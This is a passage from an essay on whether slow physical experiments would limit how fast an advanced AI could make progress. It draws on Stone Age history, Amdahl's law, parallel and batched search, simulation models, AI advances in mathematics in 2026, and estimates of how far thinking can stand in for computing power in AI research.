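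However, other finds make a genetic upgrade to the brain an unlikely explanation. Many of the supposedly modern behaviours appeared in Africa between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, then disappeared and came back much later. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out that a brain upgrade about 100,000 years ago could explain why they appeared but not why they disappeared. An upgrade 50,000 years ago would have come too late to explain their first appearance. Powell and colleagues add that people had already begun to spread out of Africa by then, so the mutation would have had to reach populations scattered over several continents.

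Neanderthals complicate things further because they also used pigments, made standardized tools and buried their dead, as a Project Syndicate essay notes. It adds that farming took 7,000 years to reach England from the Near East. Nobody concludes from that delay that England's hunter-gatherers were less intelligent than the first farmers, so a similar gap in the Stone Age is poor evidence of a difference in brains.

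Over much longer periods, brains and tools do seem to have changed together. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) reports that human ancestors made much the same kind of stone handaxe from roughly 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago, while their brains stayed about the same size. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) argues that tools helped shape hands, minds and language, and that biology affected which tools people made. So better brains may have mattered even though a late mutation doesn't explain the last 50,000 years.

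### Slow tests or lost answers?

Most Stone Age experiments gave quick results. An archer sees at once where an arrow lands, and a fisherman knows by evening whether a new net works. Even at one trial a year, 200,000 years would have allowed 200,000 trials, one after another. The wait for results therefore can't explain most of humanity's slow progress on its own. A sceptic could reply that useful results were rare and hard to interpret, as with manioc, and that people needed an enormous number of trials because they had so little theory to guide them. That is plausible, but it means that the pace of progress depended on how well people reasoned, and an AI might reason much better.

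Lost knowledge could have a larger effect. Suppose a people invents two techniques every thousand years, and each technique lasts an average of 5,000 years before it is lost. Eventually losses balance inventions, and the number of techniques stays at about ten. Without any losses, they would have 600 after 300,000 years. This is only a toy calculation, but it shows how a people could keep inventing things for a very long time without accumulating many techniques.

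The archaeological record looks more like this than like slow, steady growth. In Africa, beads and engravings appeared, disappeared and returned. Stone blades appeared and disappeared repeatedly in Europe, Africa and the Near East. Simple skills lasted much better, as Henrich's model predicts. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (2025) examined African sites from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago and found no sign that anyone ever forgot how to make basic stone tools.

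Still, a technique can disappear without anyone forgetting it. People may have stopped making beads because fashions changed, or a whole group may have died out in a drought. Archaeologists also have trouble measuring how much knowledge accumulated. According to *The archaeology of climate change* (2025), research on cumulative culture concentrates on how people learn and neglects ways of measuring change in the objects they made.

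Even a perfect record of losses would leave the speed of invention uncertain. In the toy calculation, a people who invented twenty techniques every thousand years and kept each for only 500 would also end up with about ten. An archaeologist who found those ten could not easily tell the two peoples apart. But if both stopped forgetting, the faster inventors would progress ten times as fast as the others. An AI that forgets nothing would likewise progress only as fast as it could find new things out, and we can't infer that speed from the Stone Age.

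Slow tests and lost knowledge also make each other worse. If the students in Lille had lost their best wheel settings, they could have found them again in about ten minutes. A village that lost the recipe for manioc might have needed generations of illness to recover it. So if losses held people back for a long time, rediscovery must usually have been slow, because tests took years, too few people were trying, or nobody knew what to look for.

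The sceptics have a stronger argument from more recent history. By 5,000 years ago some societies had writing, a steady climate and millions of people, yet steam-powered industry was still nearly 5,000 years away. Forgetting and small populations are much weaker explanations for that delay. But hardly anyone was doing systematic experiments for most of that time, so the delay doesn't show how long the necessary experiments would have taken someone who set out to do them.

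## How far speed and parallel copies can shorten a series of experiments

Faster thinking saves only the time between tests. Running more tests at once can reduce the number of serial rounds, sometimes from hundreds to one and sometimes not at all, depending on how the results of one test affect the next.

### Faster thinking and the shopping trip

On their *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the limit on speed with a shopping trip. A shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the store and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours instead of three, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even if the car arrived instantly, the shopper would still spend an hour in the store, so the trip could never be more than three times as fast.

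Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the original time stays the same and everything else becomes *N* times as fast, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

For the shopping trip, *s* is 1/3 and *N* is 10, so the denominator is 1/3 + 1/15, or 0.4, and the speedup is 2.5. As *N* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 1/*s*, which here is 3.

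For an AI doing research, *s* is the share of a project's calendar time that people now spend waiting for tests. If they spend half the project waiting, a mind that thinks infinitely fast would only double the pace. If they spend a hundredth of it waiting, a mind 10,000 times as fast as a person's would finish the project about 99 times as fast. The tenfold speedup that Amodei estimates for biology could come from faster thinking alone only if biologists spent no more than a tenth of each project waiting for cells, animals and equipment. That is hard to believe, so most of the gain would have to come from needing fewer experiments, running more of them at once, or making each one quicker.

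The law takes its name from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who doubted that linking many processors together would achieve much. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were for housekeeping, such as managing data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought programmers might halve that share in a specialized machine, but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. The machine would then be at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors did the rest of the work. People who expect experiments to slow AI could cite this limit, while those who disagree could cite Amdahl's remark that engineers had got past every earlier bottleneck in sequential computers, even though nobody could easily foresee how.

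Twenty-one years later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories had run three scientific programs more than 1,000 times as fast as one processor could. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of each program had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's formula would have allowed a speedup of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people who buy a thousand processors use them to run bigger problems. The researchers had given the machine much bigger problems, such as a more detailed simulation of the stress in a beam, and the sequential part hardly grew.

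Gustafson's machine raised throughput but left latency much as it was. Similarly, a thousand laboratories can run a thousand drug trials in the time one laboratory takes to run one. This helps anyone who wants many new drugs but does little for a patient waiting for a particular one. An AI seeking power might be in either position, depending on whether any of a thousand inventions would serve its purpose or only one would.

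### Many tests at once

Suppose chemists want to find the weakest solution of a disinfectant that kills a certain bacterium. They have 1,024 strengths, arranged in order, and know that the strongest works. Each test takes a day because the bacteria need time to grow.

If the chemists can run only one test a day, they should start in the middle, at strength 512. If that kills the bacteria, the answer is 512 or lower, and otherwise it is higher. Either result rules out half the possibilities. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one, so they finish in ten days.

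With 31 tests a day, they can try strengths 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 992 on the first day. The results show which group of 32 strengths contains the answer, and they can find it with 31 more tests within that group on the second day. With 1,023 tests a day, they can try every strength except the strongest and finish in one day.

| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
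| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The general rule follows from counting groups. If the chemists run *k* well-spaced tests, they divide the possibilities into *k* + 1 groups, and the results leave only one of these. Each round therefore divides the number of possibilities by *k* + 1. Starting from *N* possibilities, they are down to one after *R* rounds if

$$(k+1)^R \ge N$$

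Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of rounds that is enough:

$$R = \left\lceil \log_{k+1} N \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{\log N}{\log (k+1)} \right\rceil$$

The half-brackets mean "rounded up". Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, showed that no other choice of tests can guarantee an answer in fewer rounds. He also pointed out that running *k* tests at once makes the search only about log₂(*k* + 1) times as fast as running one at a time, so a million tests a day would make it at most about 20 times as fast.

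Going from ten days to two takes about six times as many tests, but going from two days to one multiplies that larger number by more than sixteen. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, show that the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to *R* × *N*^(1/*R*), even for methods that choose some tests at random. As they explain, someone with only one round must prepare in advance for every possible set of answers, whereas someone with two rounds can use the first answers to rule out most of the work.

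Parallel tests help far more when the possibilities have no order. Suppose the chemists have 1,024 unrelated chemicals, exactly one of which kills the bacterium. A failed test rules out only the chemical tested. By the formulas that Brânzei and colleagues derive for such searches, the chemists would need about 512 tests on average if they ran one a day, and about 1,024 if they ran them all at once. Running them all at once would take about twice as many tests but cut the average wait from nearly a year and a half to one day.

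Intelligence can reduce the number of tests a search needs. A chemist who knows that stronger solutions kill more bacteria needs ten tests to search 1,024 possibilities, while a chemist without this knowledge needs hundreds. With equipment for only one test a day, the knowledge saves more than 500 days. With equipment for a thousand tests at once, both chemists finish in a day and the knowledge saves only money. Plentiful cheap tests and good knowledge can therefore substitute for each other, but neither can make the bacteria grow faster.

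Copying an AI doesn't add laboratory equipment, so parallel copies would raise the number of tests only if thinking or labour had been limiting it, or if the copies could get more equipment.

### Noisy results in a few batches

In medicine, a single test rarely shows whether a treatment works, because patients can recover on a bad treatment or die on a good one. Statisticians study this as a "bandit problem", named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to find the best one without losing too much money on the others. The ideal gambler would look at every result before making the next bet. A doctor who did the same, waiting six months for each patient's outcome, could treat only two patients a year.

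Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how much doctors lose by treating patients in a few large batches instead of one at a time. In their method, half the patients in the first batch get one treatment and half get the other. If one treatment is clearly ahead, everybody after that gets it. If not, the doctors repeat the comparison with a bigger batch, and before the last batch they commit to whichever treatment is leading. The batch sizes matter a lot. Under the paper's formulas, doctors with 10,000 patients and three batches would compare the treatments on a few hundred patients, then on one or two thousand more if necessary, and give the leading treatment to everybody else.

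The measure of success is *regret*, the total benefit that patients miss because some of them got the worse treatment. With *T* patients and *M* batches, the regret in the worst case grows approximately as

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, this comes to 10,000 with two batches, about 2,700 with three and about 1,250 with five. The ideal method, which uses each patient's result before treating the next, gets 1,000, so five batches are almost as good as a million. The number of batches needed to come close to the ideal grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*, so going from a million patients to a million million would add only one batch.

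Using fewer batches can save years. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that checks people for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. Their method would take a year and a half, while a standard method that reacts to results more often could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years. In their simulations the standard method usually gave patients somewhat better outcomes, but in one set of runs with between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, five well-chosen batches did better than the standard method's 50 or so.

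Later work has found the same pattern in harder problems. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) deals with quantities that vary smoothly over infinitely many possible settings, as the yield of a reaction might vary with temperature. Experimenters still need a small number of batches, on the order of the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*, even if they choose the batch sizes as they go. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025), the best option depends on the features of each case, as the best drug might depend on a patient's age. Working in batches unavoidably worsens results there only if the number of batches falls below a similar threshold.

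Exchanges of results between laboratories can be nearly as rare. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) considers several learners who each run their own tests to find a good option. If they share results only once, the speedup is in general at most the square root of their number, so 10,000 learners are at most 100 times as fast as one. To get the full 10,000-fold speedup they need more exchanges, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision they want. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) later worked out almost exactly how the speedup depends on the number of exchanges. Copies of an AI can exchange results in seconds, so the exchanges would seldom be the obstacle, but each copy would still need its own supply of tests.

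These results are the best mathematical support for people who expect AI to get around slow experiments. They weaken the common intuition that learning from experience requires a long sequence of small steps. However, they all assume that the options are available from the start. The doctors are choosing between two existing treatments and don't have to invent a third in response to the first batch's results.

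### Steps that depend on one another

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) works through an example from a 1961 paper by Richard Nelson, an economist who studied parallel research for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In the example, a prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. If the design is poor, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

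With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two at once lowers the chance of having only poor prototypes to 36%, the expected time to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88 million. Each further prototype saves less time and raises the cost, so with five the project is expected to take about 42 months and cost $104 million. The project can't take less than 40 months however many prototypes are built, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and then 20 months of development.

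The best number of prototypes to build depends on the cost of delay. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the best number is three. If his other figures stay the same but each month costs $10 million, the best number rises only to six. A very impatient AI would therefore gain little from building dozens of prototypes, unless good designs were much rarer than in this example.

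Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out. The Air Force could build one prototype, look at the result, and build another only if the design was poor, up to three in all. This is the cheapest plan, at $80.4 million, but it takes 65.7 months. In other calculations, Scherer found that spreading trials over two periods was considerably more profitable than running them all at once, but that a third or fourth period added little. As with the batches of patients, most of the benefit comes from the first chance to learn from earlier results.

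Nelson's 1959 memorandum *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends parallel projects when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project met at least the first two conditions. According to Scherer, the US authorities first backed five ways of making material for a bomb, at about $100 million each, and continued four into production. Experts changed their minds several times between 1940 and 1943 about which was most promising, so choosing a single method early would have been risky.

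Pursuing five methods at once takes about five times the resources of pursuing one. The resources needed grow much faster if several uncertain steps follow one another. For example, a chemist might make a drug in six steps, with ten possible catalysts for each, where the product of each step is the raw material for the next. A chemist who completes one step at a time runs ten reactions, waits for the analysis, keeps the best product and moves on. This takes 60 reactions and six waits for results.

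An impatient chemist could skip the waits by carrying all ten products forward. Trying ten catalysts on each would give 100 products after the second step, 1,000 after the third and a million after the sixth. In general, hedging over *b* options for *d* steps means preparing

$$b^d$$

different versions. Having enough equipment for a thousand times as many reactions would allow the chemist to hedge only three steps further ahead. (Checking after every second step would be a reasonable compromise, with three waits and 330 reactions.) And the impatient chemist saves only the time spent on analysis. The six reactions still have to happen one after another, because nobody can run the second without the product of the first.

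The 1,023 tests of disinfectant follow the same arithmetic. Finding the right strength takes ten yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. To ask all the questions at once, the chemists had to prepare for one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions and so on up to 512, which adds up to 1,023. They could do this because all 1,024 strengths were already on the shelf, whereas the drug chemist's later products don't exist until somebody makes the earlier ones.

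In a chain like this, good judgement helps much more than extra equipment. Suppose the chemist knows enough to narrow ten catalysts to two at each step. Trying every remaining combination across the six steps then takes 64 versions instead of a million. A chemist who could pick the right catalyst 90% of the time could make the drug without stopping to check each guess, and would succeed about 53% of the time with six steps but only about 12% with twenty. After a failure, it might be unclear which step had gone wrong.

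Experiments can be run in parallel only if someone has already thought of them. A laboratory in 1990 could not have run experiments on gene editing with CRISPR alongside the work that revealed what CRISPR was. A better mind might think of more of the options in advance, and the two sides probably disagree most about this. The sceptics think that the results of one experiment usually have to suggest the next, while their opponents think that a more imaginative researcher could often have thought of the next experiment without those results.

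The speedups from faster thinking, parallel tests and shorter tests multiply. Take a project of 30 rounds, each with three weeks of thinking and preparation followed by a one-week test, for a total of 120 weeks. If an AI made the thinking and preparation almost instant, the project would take 30 weeks. If each round halved the range of possible answers, running 31 tests at a time would cut the 30 rounds to six, and the project to six weeks. If the AI also found a test that took a day instead of a week, the project would take six days, or 1/140 of the original time. But if each round had to build on the result of the last in ways that nobody could prepare for, the extra tests would save nothing and the project would take 30 days, which is still 28 times as fast as the original.

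In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a pessimistic case in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress. This is the same logarithmic relationship as in the disinfectant search. In their main model, a hundred times the effort gives about thirty times the speed, which is closer to the search through unrelated chemicals. Science presumably contains both kinds of problem, as well as chains of experiments where extra effort achieves nothing.

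### Luuk's model of better judgement

Luuk, the Pfizer researcher who argued that Archimedes had too many missing steps ahead of him, has built a model of what better judgement can add when tests take a fixed time. An agent picks one hypothesis at a time from a pool and tests it. A share *r* of the hypotheses are productive, meaning that a test of them leads to progress. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, it picks the best productive hypothesis available. The rest of the time it picks at random, and has a chance *r* of hitting on a productive one by luck. The chance that any given test is productive is therefore

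$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

If β₁ belongs to the more intelligent of two agents and β₂ to the other, the first agent's advantage is the ratio of their chances:

$$M = \frac{\beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)\,r}{\beta_2 + (1-\beta_2)\,r}$$

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for a regular one. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 91% of its tests and the regular one on 19%, so *M* is about 4.8. If half are productive, *M* is only about 1.7, because even random picks often succeed. As productive hypotheses become very rare, random picks almost never succeed, and *M* approaches its upper limit of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9.

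Luuk then ran simulations that mixed 100 real hypotheses with 900 worthless ones. The agents began with a tenth of the real hypotheses already confirmed, and could test some of the others only after confirming the hypotheses those depended on. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital world and 100 in the physical world. The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the progress it could.

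| Agent | β | Digital world | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect picker | 1.0 | 9.4 | 902 |

The superintelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as the regular one in the digital world and 8.9 times as fast in the physical world, close to the maximum of 9. But even an agent that picked perfectly needed 902 units in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes that slow tests impose a minimum time on progress that intelligence can't reduce.

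He also sees a dilemma for people who expect AI to become powerful within weeks. In an easier simulation with no worthless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as the regular one (12 units against 22). With three worthless hypotheses for every real one, it was 7.5 times as fast (13 units against 98), mainly because the regular agent slowed down. An AI can therefore have a large lead over humans without making fast progress, and people who argue about AI sometimes confuse the two.

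The gap between 9.4 and 902 is weaker evidence about the real world than it appears. The perfect picker ran about nine tests in each world, and the physical world was roughly a hundred times slower because Luuk made each test take a hundred times as long. (He also made the physical world more complicated, but this had little effect on the number of tests the perfect picker needed.) He acknowledges that a fixed test time is the model's strongest assumption. He thinks a new kind of test is itself a hypothesis that takes time to check, but he accepts that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. A single hundredfold speedup in the physical tests would remove nearly the whole gap.

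The agents also test one hypothesis at a time. An agent with no judgement that could run a thousand tests at once could test every available hypothesis in each round and keep the best. The perfect picker chooses that same hypothesis by foresight, so the two would finish in about the same time. The model's measure of the value of intelligence therefore depends on a shortage of equipment as well as on slow tests. Luuk replies to such objections that parallel tests raise throughput but often can't reduce latency, and that discoveries build on one another. Both points are true and support his floor, but they don't support a ninefold limit on one agent's advantage over another, because that advantage depends on how many tests each can run.

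The ceiling of 9 is the ratio of the two values of β that Luuk chose. He also tried weaker agents. Against one with a β of 0.009, the ceiling was 100 and the superintelligent agent was about 55 times as fast in both worlds. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so we can't use the model to predict how much faster an AI would be. But it does show that better choices of experiment can't help much if human scientists already choose well.

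That conclusion holds only for agents that learn about one hypothesis from each test. The chemists with the disinfectant learned about 512 strengths from their first test, and pooling many samples in one experiment can have a similar effect. Luuk answers that richer tests would reduce the number of experiments by a constant factor, and that his ceiling already allows for this because the perfect picker wastes almost no tests. But the perfect picker still needs a separate test for each discovery, so an agent that could confirm three discoveries with one experiment could beat it.

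Luuk's agents also do not become more intelligent during a run. Confirming some hypotheses opens up others, which he regards as a miniature version of an AI improving itself. But β and the length of a test stay the same throughout. His opponents have in mind an AI that uses its early discoveries to choose better experiments or build faster instruments, and the model cannot represent this.

Most of these objections don't refute the claim that there is a minimum time. If a goal requires *n* tests that must follow one another, and each takes a time τ, nobody can reach it in less than *n* × τ. Nine tests of six months each take four and a half years, while nine tests of an hour each take a little more than a working day. Better theories and instruments could reduce both *n* and τ, but the model can't predict by how much, and nobody has counted how many successive tests a real goal such as curing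 a particular cancer would need.

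## Fields where the whole experiment runs on a computer

In a *computer-only field*, such as pure mathematics, researchers can both produce ideas and check them on a computer. If slow physical tests hold AI back, AI should advance fastest in these fields, and so far it has. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics, including one from 1859.

### Go

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without any human games, starting from the rules and random play. Before each move it ran about 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. The software then adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the moves the search had rated best and to the actual winner. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better games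 for the network to learn from.

After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It had played 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

At 0.4 seconds a move, a game of 200 moves took about 80 seconds, so playing 4.9 million games one after another would have taken more than 12 years. DeepMind needed only three days because it ran well over a thousand games at once. The program still had to improve one step at a time, since each version learned from the games of earlier ones. But DeepMind's software checked for a better version about every six minutes, which allowed about 700 rounds in the three days. A plant breeder with one harvest a year would need about 700 years to complete that many rounds.

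### Mathematics and computer science

Mathematics also has rules that a computer can enforce. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. An AI working in Lean can try a step, find out whether it is valid, and try another, much as AlphaGo Zero tried moves. Other problems have answers that a short program can score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites a piece of code and keeps the versions that score well. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best known method for such matrices had needed 49.

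Larger results followed quickly in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, includes answers to two more of Erdős's problems. In September, Scientific American reports, another OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on that proof, according to the Los Alamos researcher DeBardeleben.

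In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, sorted into 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, working through all 4,000 problems one at a time would have taken about 500 days. But almost none of the problems depended on solving another first, so 4,000 copies of the model could in principle have finished in an afternoon. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

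Matrix multiplication is a good measure of the change in pace because a single number records the progress. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The obvious method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two square tables with *n* rows, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. Mathematicians wanted to find the smallest possible exponent. Maier (2026) gives the history in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work had brought it to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's model got it below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October.

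Several mathematicians soon proved the October result in their own ways, and by the end of the month Shpilka (2026) had written it up for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better than 9/4. Many experts had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. The result concerns how the work grows as matrices become very large, and Maier expects it to make no difference to practical computing.

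Prime numbers thin out fairly regularly as one counts higher, but with many small irregularities, and the Riemann hypothesis sets a precise limit on how large those irregularities can be. Equivalently, it is the claim that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prove it, in which an unreleased version of Claude only raised the share of these points known to lie on the line. That was on 10 August. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October an AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

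Alpöge had spent months working with Claude on the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof is evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, and the October collection is better evidence of what an AI can do with little help.

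*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how a proof of 17 million lines of Lean was checked in a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the proof itself. By contrast, physicists waited 48 years to detect the Higgs boson after predicting it.

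Understanding the proof will take much longer. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas, according to Torres. But other AI systems can use the theorem straight away, even if no one understands why it is true.

Checking can also take a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, points out that the May disproof of Erdős's conjecture filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. The short version could cite a deep theorem, while the Lean version had to include a full proof of that theorem because nobody had yet written one in Lean. Proofs that have not been formalized this way are less reliable. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts after a sign error came to light. DeBardeleben thinks the slow part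 of mathematics is now checking, correcting and absorbing results.

### Records for the largest networks

The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest possible network given a limit on how many links each point can have and how many steps apart any two points can be. Suppose each point may have three links and any two points must be within two steps. From one point, you can reach at most three others in one step and two more from each of those, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. A network with ten exists. For most larger cases nobody knows the maximum size, and mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks found so far.

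The table covers 126 combinations of links and steps. Its log lists 192 new records for 80 of these combinations between the start of 2026 and 7 October, or about two records every three days. DeBardeleben takes this as a sign of how fast a field can move when a computer can both suggest and check answers. Checking a proposed network is easy because a program only has to count the steps between its points.

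However, as DeBardeleben says, the log doesn't prove that AI found the new records, and earlier years are incompletely documented. More people may also have taken an interest in the problem, or had faster computers. And a count of records doesn't show which are networks with one extra point and which are new ideas about how to build networks.

### What mathematics can show about other sciences

Physical experiments may not explain the whole difference in pace between mathematics and biology, because the two fields differ in other ways that also favour AI in mathematics. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can train a model by rewarding valid ones. Mathematicians write down most of what they know, whereas much of a biologist's skill is tacit. Nobody needs permission to try to prove a theorem. AI companies can also choose which problems to try and which successes to announce, although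 OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems gives some idea of how many attempts failed.

Comparing mathematics with its own past avoids most of these difficulties. Mathematicians never had to wait for a crop or a patient, yet the Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. They lacked the right idea, and more and better thinking eventually produced it. This supports Bostrom's view that brain power limits progress, at least in mathematics. It is also some evidence against *Limits to Learning*, which predicts that a mind at the edge of human knowledge will face the same slow search as everyone else. In mathematics, AI still had to search, but it finished very quickly.

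The result weakens Luuk's argument less, because he had exempted mathematics from the need for experiments. It even gives some support to his point about missing steps. Torres reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude therefore started much closer to step 950 than to step 150. The history of mathematics can't show how much progress in biology depends on new ideas and how much depends on experiments on cells.

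Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He says that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035. His main worry is that AI research is also testable. If AI became much better at improving AI, it might soon become better at choosing experiments in every other field.

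### AI research and the shortage of computing power

An experiment in AI research usually means changing how a model learns, training it, and measuring how well it does. This all happens on computers, but training a large model can occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks. A million AI researchers with clever ideas would still have to share the available chips, so their progress would depend partly on how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

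Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that describes how easily one input can replace another. Gas and electric ovens are good substitutes, because a bakery can use either. Bakers and ovens are complements, because a hundred bakers sharing one oven will make little more bread than two bakers would. Economists can estimate the elasticity from companies' choices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, the elasticity is 2.

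The usual formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *K* is the computing power available for research, *L* is the amount of thinking or labour, σ is the elasticity and *F* is the resulting research effort. Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, so *F* is also 1, and AI then raises *L* to 100 while *K* stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, the powers become −1 and *F* is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 2, the inner powers become square roots and *F* is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

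| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 7 | 273 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, the shortage of chips eventually stops extra labour from helping. Above 1 there is no such ceiling.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI that could do AI research would set off explosive progress even if nobody bought more chips. They collected 27 observations, each recording one company's staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of renting that power in one year.

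The first model has two inputs, computing power and labour. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes. A careful researcher might, for example, replace one large experiment with several small ones or think harder about which to run.

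In the second model, the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. Those AI models grew so much between 2016 and 2024 that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The second model's estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

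So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second model. If a run with a thousandth of the computing power predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. Their conclusion doesn't change as long as that number stays fixed. But an AI that kept getting better at predicting large models from small ones would in effect keep increasing the number of experiments the company could run with the same computing power. Better algorithms don't help in the same way, because they raise the effective size of the experiments and of the company's best models equally.

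The evidence for the second model has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company spent on research, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant in their data, as they admit in a footnote, so it is hard to learn from the data how companies trade experiments against labour.

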